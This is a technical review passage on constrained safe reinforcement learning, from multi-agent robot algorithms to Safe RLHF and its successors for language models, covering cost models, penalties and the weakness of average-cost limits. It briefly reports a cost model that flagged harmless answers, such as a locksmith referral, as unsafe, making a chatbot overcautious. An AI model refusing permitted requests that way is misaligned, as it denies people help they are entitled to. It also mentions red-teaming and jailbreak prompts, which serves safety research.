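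MAPPO-Lagrangian would avoid this ratchet if it really reset λ to zero on every turn, as its pseudocode indicates, but it would have to rebuild the penalty each time. The 2021 experiments don't settle this, because every limit in them was above zero. In their review, Gu and colleagues themselves warn that a limit of zero can ruin the reward.

Zhang and colleagues at MIT avoid both the multiplier and the total cost. Their method, DGPPO, learns to predict the worst danger ahead of each state under the current policy. A state is safe if even the worst moment ahead of it is safe. Training then requires that no action move this prediction towards the safety limit too fast. The update improves the reward where the policy meets this requirement and reduces the violation where it doesn't. The team adapted this switching rule from CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation), an earlier single-agent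 method.

DGPPO also counts only violations when it averages the safety requirement over states, because in an ordinary average a comfortable margin in one state would cancel a violation in another. Its average can therefore be zero only if there are practically no violations. In tests on three simulation engines, DGPPO kept close to 100% of agents safe and performed its tasks about as well as methods that ignored safety. The same settings worked for every task, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a lot of tuning.

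### The review and its five questions

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* places this work in a field about two decades old. Gu and colleagues organise the review around five questions, called "2H3W" for two hows and three whats: how to find a safe policy, how much training data that takes, what applications exist, what benchmarks can test the methods fairly, and what challenges remain.

They answer the first question mostly by cataloguing methods, most prominently the Lagrangian and trust-region families. For the Lagrangian family, they report the theoretical result that there is no duality gap, so solving the problem through its multipliers gives the same best reward as solving the constrained problem directly, even though the problem is not convex. Their practical complaints are mostly the familiar ones about safety and stability during training, along with learning rates that are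 hard to tune.

Gu and colleagues are sceptical of the approximations in CPO and its relatives, because nobody had analysed how far the simplified problem's solution can be from the original's. Recovery steps also use up samples without improving the reward. Several later methods try to keep the benefits while reducing these drawbacks. MAFOCOPS takes its name and two-step design from one of them, the single-agent method FOCOPS. Gu and colleagues do not name a best method, and later experiments would not have supported naming one.

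### How much data a safe policy needs

The second question has a more mathematical answer. The review's tables list how many samples various algorithms need to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible one. The number depends on the number of states |S|, the number of actions |A| and the discount factor. As a yardstick, Gu and colleagues give a lower bound, which no algorithm can beat in the worst case:

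|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Take a small problem with 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The numerator is 1,000 and the denominator is 0.001 × 0.01, so the bound is 10⁸ samples. For CRPO the formula is |S| |A| / ((1 − γ)⁷ ε⁴), which gives 10¹⁴. Ignoring constants, the tables imply the following for algorithms that learn without a model of the environment:

| Algorithm | Samples in the example |
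|---|---|
| Lower bound | 10⁸ |
| Randomised primal–dual | 10⁹ |
| NPG-PD | 10¹² |
| CRPO | 10¹⁴ |
| Triple-Q | 10³¹ |
| Online NPG-PD | 10³⁶ |

At 1,000 samples a second, collecting 10⁸ samples takes a little over a day and collecting 10¹⁴ takes about 3,200 years, so CRPO would be impractical if it really needed 10¹⁴. The figures for the algorithms are upper bounds, meaning the number of samples proven to be enough in the worst case. A loose proof gives a large number even when the algorithm is quick. DGPPO's success with a rule adapted from CRPO shows that such a bound is a poor guide to how an algorithm performs in practice.

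The review's table and text give different formulas for one algorithm, ConRL. The table has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator and the text has (1 − γ)⁶, a thousandfold difference when γ = 0.9. The tables also have little bearing on the robot experiments, because they don't include CPO or MACPO and their formulas assume a countable list of states, whereas a robot's joints move through a continuous range of positions.

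### Unsolved problems

Gu and colleagues close with a long list of open problems, several of which later researchers have worked on. They ask how to assign each agent its share of the cost, which is SafeDiSTL's subject, and how to handle several different constraints at once, as Du and colleagues try to do. They also ask how one algorithm can reach zero cost on different tasks without retuning, which is roughly what DGPPO is meant to do. Finally, they want methods that stay safe with a million agents or more, and ways to transfer policies from simulators to real robots, whose sensors are noisy and sometimes faulty.

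The list also includes problems outside algorithm design. There were no industrial standards for deploying reinforcement learning, and no agreement on whether the programmer or the user is responsible when a robot hurts someone. Someone also has to decide what a self-driving car should do if it can avoid a lorry only by swerving into a cyclist.

The problem most relevant to later work on language models is that people may misstate what they want. Gu and colleagues argue that researchers usually assume instructions are honest and accurate, and underestimate the consequences when they are not. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks. They add that several people may train the same system and want different things from it. A constrained algorithm offers no protection against careless or malicious judgements, because it enforces whatever cost it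 receives.

The May 2024 version of the review lists five directions for future research, including learning safe and diverse behaviour from human feedback, "like ChatGPT". In this proposal, a robot would learn safe behaviour from one person's feedback and then adapt to the preferences of others. The review first appeared in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, so the authors must have added the line in a revision. Yang's team had already published Safe RLHF by May 2024, so the dates don't support reading the line as a forecast of that work.

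## How constrained optimisation passed into language model alignment

In 2023 Yang's team released two tools for safe reinforcement learning. OmniSafe is a library of algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, and Safety-Gymnasium is a collection of simulated environments that builds on OpenAI's Safety Gym. That October, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied the same kind of constraint to a chatbot. Yang and the paper's four equal first authors, Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan, Ruiyang Sun and Jiaming Ji, had all worked on both tools.

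The link to the 2021 algorithms is weaker. Yang is the only author that Safe RLHF shares with the MACPO paper or the review. Safe RLHF cites neither paper, and cites Altman's book for the constrained Markov decision process. Language model alignment therefore adopted the general framework of separate reward and cost with an adjustable penalty, but not MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian.

### How Safe RLHF learns reward and cost

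In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of one.

Annotators find it hard to give a single ranking when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so an annotator who can give only one ranking has to decide which matters more.

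In Safe RLHF, annotators first label each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime. Annotators then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall ranking.

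The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It assumes that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is:

σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the differences between scores affect the probability, so adding 10 to every score would fit the rankings equally well. That is harmless for a reward, but a limit on cost is meaningful only if the cost has a fixed zero.

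The cost model gets its zero from the safety labels. For a pair in which answer A is more harmful than answer B, training minimises:

−log σ(C(A) − C(B)) − log σ(s_A C(A)) − log σ(s_B C(B))

Here s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term makes the order of the costs match the ranking. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. On their own, these two terms would make σ(C) the estimated probability that an annotator calls the answer harmful, so a cost of 2 would mean 88% and a cost of −2 would mean 12%.

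### The adjustable penalty

Dai and colleagues then train the language model with PPO. The combined advantage is the one in MAPPO-Lagrangian, divided by 1 + λ so that the updates don't grow with the penalty:

(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

If J is a moving average of recent costs minus the limit, the rule for updating λ is:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α λ J

Because the rule updates the logarithm of λ, λ never reaches zero, but it recovers slowly from a low value. With α = 0.04 and an excess of 2, λ rises from 1 to about 1.08 in one update. Starting from 0.1, it rises by less than 0.001.

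The objective also penalises KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. This penalty keeps the model close to a fixed starting point, which discourages it from getting high scores with degraded text. CPO's trust region, by contrast, moves with the policy.

### What changed from the robot setting

| | Robot experiments of 2021 | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cost | A programmed rule, such as distance from a wall | A model trained on human judgements |
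| Possible values | 0 or 1 at each step | Any number, positive or negative, once per answer |
| Limit | 0.2 to 30, depending on the task | 0 in the first round, −3 in the next two |
| Learners | Several agents, updated in turn | One language model |

With only one learner, the random update order and the adjusted data have no purpose. A robot receives a cost on the step when it enters danger, but the cost model scores an answer only after its last token, so training has to attribute the harm to particular words. Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, not conversations in which harm builds up over several turns.

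An old objection to the Lagrangian method is that it produces unsafe policies before it converges. This matters much less when training a chatbot, because its harmful answers during training go only to the scoring models and the annotators.

A learned cost can be wrong. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or harmful and misclassified about one in seven.

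### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave a mixture of safe and harmful answers. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected new human judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the latest model with prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and added the successful ones to the training set.

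Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. The model also became more helpful, which it could not have done by refusing every question. In human comparisons it gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means beating Alpaca-7B about 89% and 80% of the time.

This result should be credited to the whole procedure, including the new attack prompts, and not only to the constraint. Dai and colleagues did test the effect of ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When they trained on a single overall ranking of the first round's answers, helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

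Safe RLHF also compared its adjustable penalty with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the adjustable penalty. These results are good evidence that a good fixed weight is hard to guess, but weaker evidence that the weight has to change during training, because in a well-behaved problem a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value gives the same solution. No run tested a weight between 2 and 5.

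### The averaging problem

Dai and colleagues first state the problem as requiring C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They then replace this with a limit on the average of C, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for all possible answers.

A model can satisfy a limit on average cost while still giving harmful answers. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 although a tenth of its answers are harmful. The stricter limit of −3 doesn't rule this out, because the average falls to −3.1 if the 90 safe answers each have a cost of −4.

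Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so an especially safe answer about gardening can offset a harmful one about explosives. In the robot experiments, costs were never below zero, so a very safe step could not make up for a dangerous one. One advantage of negative costs is that the Lagrange multiplier λ can fall even when the cost limit is zero.

### Checking the limit on new prompts

Several later methods keep the separate reward and cost but change the constraint. Yaswanth Chittepu of the University of Massachusetts Amherst is first author of three of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first, HC-RLHF, which addresses the risk that a model appears to meet the limit only because of the particular prompts used in training. The method sets some prompts aside for a final test. Training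 uses a stricter constraint by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. The test calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost, and the algorithm returns the model only if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show that the test can catch an unsafe model. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

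The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't solve the averaging problem. The 100 answers in the first example have a standard deviation of 1.8. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on their average cost is about −0.17, so the model passes the test even though 10% of its answers are harmful. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training, but people trying to break the model will send different ones.

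Chittepu and colleagues drop the safety labels and train the cost model only on rankings. This creates a further problem because adding the same constant to every cost would fit the rankings equally well, so a cost of zero no longer has to mark the boundary between safe and harmful.

### Limiting the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses averaging more directly with RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), which compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of the model before reinforcement learning. In effect, RAD sorts each model's answers from lowest to highest cost, compares them rank by rank and adds up the reductions. It requires the total to reach a set amount, equivalent to an average reduction of 10 per answer in the experiments.

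The basic version counts reductions in cost but ignores increases, so a new model can pass even if its worst answers have become worse. Suppose the old model's costs are 0 for 90 answers and +5 for another ten, and the new model's are −12 for the 90 and +6 for the ten. The counted reduction averages 10.8, so the new model passes. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if such increases vanish, and write that the increases typically approach zero as training converges.

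A weighted version can concentrate on the worst answers. If it looks only at the costliest tenth, the new model in this example fails, because there is no reduction there to count. Results for four of the seven weightings, on a 3-billion-parameter model, support this approach:

| Method | Safe answers | Wins and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, all ranks equal | 92% | 38.0% and 39.8% |
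| RAD, around one chosen rank | 88% | 39.6% and 31.8% |
| RAD, costliest answers only | 97% | 28.6% and 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially with cost | 96% | 28.0% and 19.9% |

On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts from outside the training data, GPT-4o-mini judged which answer was less harmful. Exponential weighting produced answers about as helpful as those from Safe RLHF, while the version that counted only the answers with the highest cost scores was less helpful. The advantage over Safe RLHF is fairly small, and the figures for safe answers come from the same cost model that guided training.

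### Errors in the cost model

Constrained optimisation does not help if the costs are wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that rankings can outweigh the safety labels. Five answers to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five labels. If all five answers are safe, the comparisons still push up the cost of the least safe one, possibly above zero, the threshold for unsafe.

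They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. One answer it marked as unsafe told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of explaining how to pick a lock. When they tested it on 1,000 of Safe RLHF's own answers, it classified only 94 as safe. Their replacement classified 786 as safe, and human experts confirmed that 714 of those were. These errors mainly make a chatbot overcautious. The result is hard to reconcile with the 85.8% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported, so differences between the test sets probably explain part of the gap.

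The replacement is a classifier, trained on 2,500 labelled answers, that scores each answer from 0 to 1. This also weakens the averaging problem, although Pandit and colleagues don't present it as a solution. Safe answers can't receive large negative scores that offset the scores of harmful ones. If every harmful answer scores at least 0.5 and the average is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of answers can be harmful.

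Their other change is a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

maximise average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

The earlier problem of maximising 10x − x² subject to x ≤ 3 shows why this is useful. An ordinary fixed penalty of 8 gives x = 1, which is needlessly cautious. With the new penalty, any λ of at least 4 gives exactly x = 3, so the designer only has to make λ large enough. The theoretical guarantee holds only if λ is large compared with the possible rewards and if training finds the best policy. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, so "certifiable" is too strong a word for the trained model.

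Human judges preferred the new model to Safe RLHF on harmlessness in 677 comparisons and preferred Safe RLHF in 455, with 40 ties. They also preferred the new model on helpfulness, by 602 to 503. The new model gave safe answers to 106 of 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, while Safe RLHF gave safe answers to 22. The researchers scored the jailbreak answers with their own cost model, so the human comparison is better evidence.

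### Cheaper ways to apply the limit

Safe RLHF is computationally demanding because it trains a reward model, a cost model and a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by training the language model directly on people's rankings of answers. This works because the reward can be inferred from how much more likely training makes each answer. DPO is difficult to apply to constrained training, which maximises reward minus λ times cost, because people rank answers by helpfulness or by harm and never by that combined quantity.

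Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, get around this with two stages. They first use DPO to train a model on the helpfulness rankings, which supplies the reward R. They then train the final policy π on the harm rankings, using the cost that its probabilities imply:

C(x, y) = [R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] / λ + a term that depends only on the prompt

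Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π₀ is the starting model. β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from π₀. If an answer is helpful but the policy makes it less likely than π₀ does, the formula implies a high cost for that answer. Training adjusts the policy until the implied costs match the harm rankings.

The method trains two models instead of three, and its basic version fits on one graphics processor. Du and colleagues also prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess cost, which shrink with more data and more training rounds. However, the practical version usually fixes λ in advance and omits restrictions that the proof needs. This version beat Beaver-v3 on questions about common misconceptions but lost on Safe RLHF's own test set. The scoring models came from the first round of Safe RLHF, which may have favoured Beaver-v3.

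*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, a method that limits cost when the language model answers, without retraining it. For each new prompt, the model writes several answers and LARA picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. LARA finds λ beforehand, using sample answers to a small set of prompts. The average cost of the ideal policy falls steadily as λ rises, so a simple search finds the value that just meets the limit.

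This makes it easy to change the limit, but each reply requires several drafts. The limit also still applies to the average. Picking the best of several answers worked better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The experiment also casts some doubt on using chatbots as judges. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with λ, and its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. Chittepu and colleagues infer that GPT-4o-mini tends to conflate the two qualities. If so, its judgements of harmlessness, including those in the HarmBench comparison, may partly reflect general answer quality.

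### Images and robots

In *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Yang's team extended Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. Images can make a request more dangerous. On the team's new data set, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of prompts with text alone and 27.6% with the matching images. Annotators also disagreed more about safety, because they focused on different parts of an image. The team therefore replaced the choice between safe and unsafe with minor, moderate and severe grades of harm.

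Ji and colleagues found constrained training highly unstable here, and often could not tell whether the data, the settings or the method was at fault. To stabilise it, they added what they call a budget bound. They report that the resulting method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%.

In 2025 the team also returned to constrained training for robots with SafeVLA, which trains a vision-language-action model to do household tasks in simulation. Such a model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The costs again come from programmed rules, because a simulator can detect a collision without human judgement.
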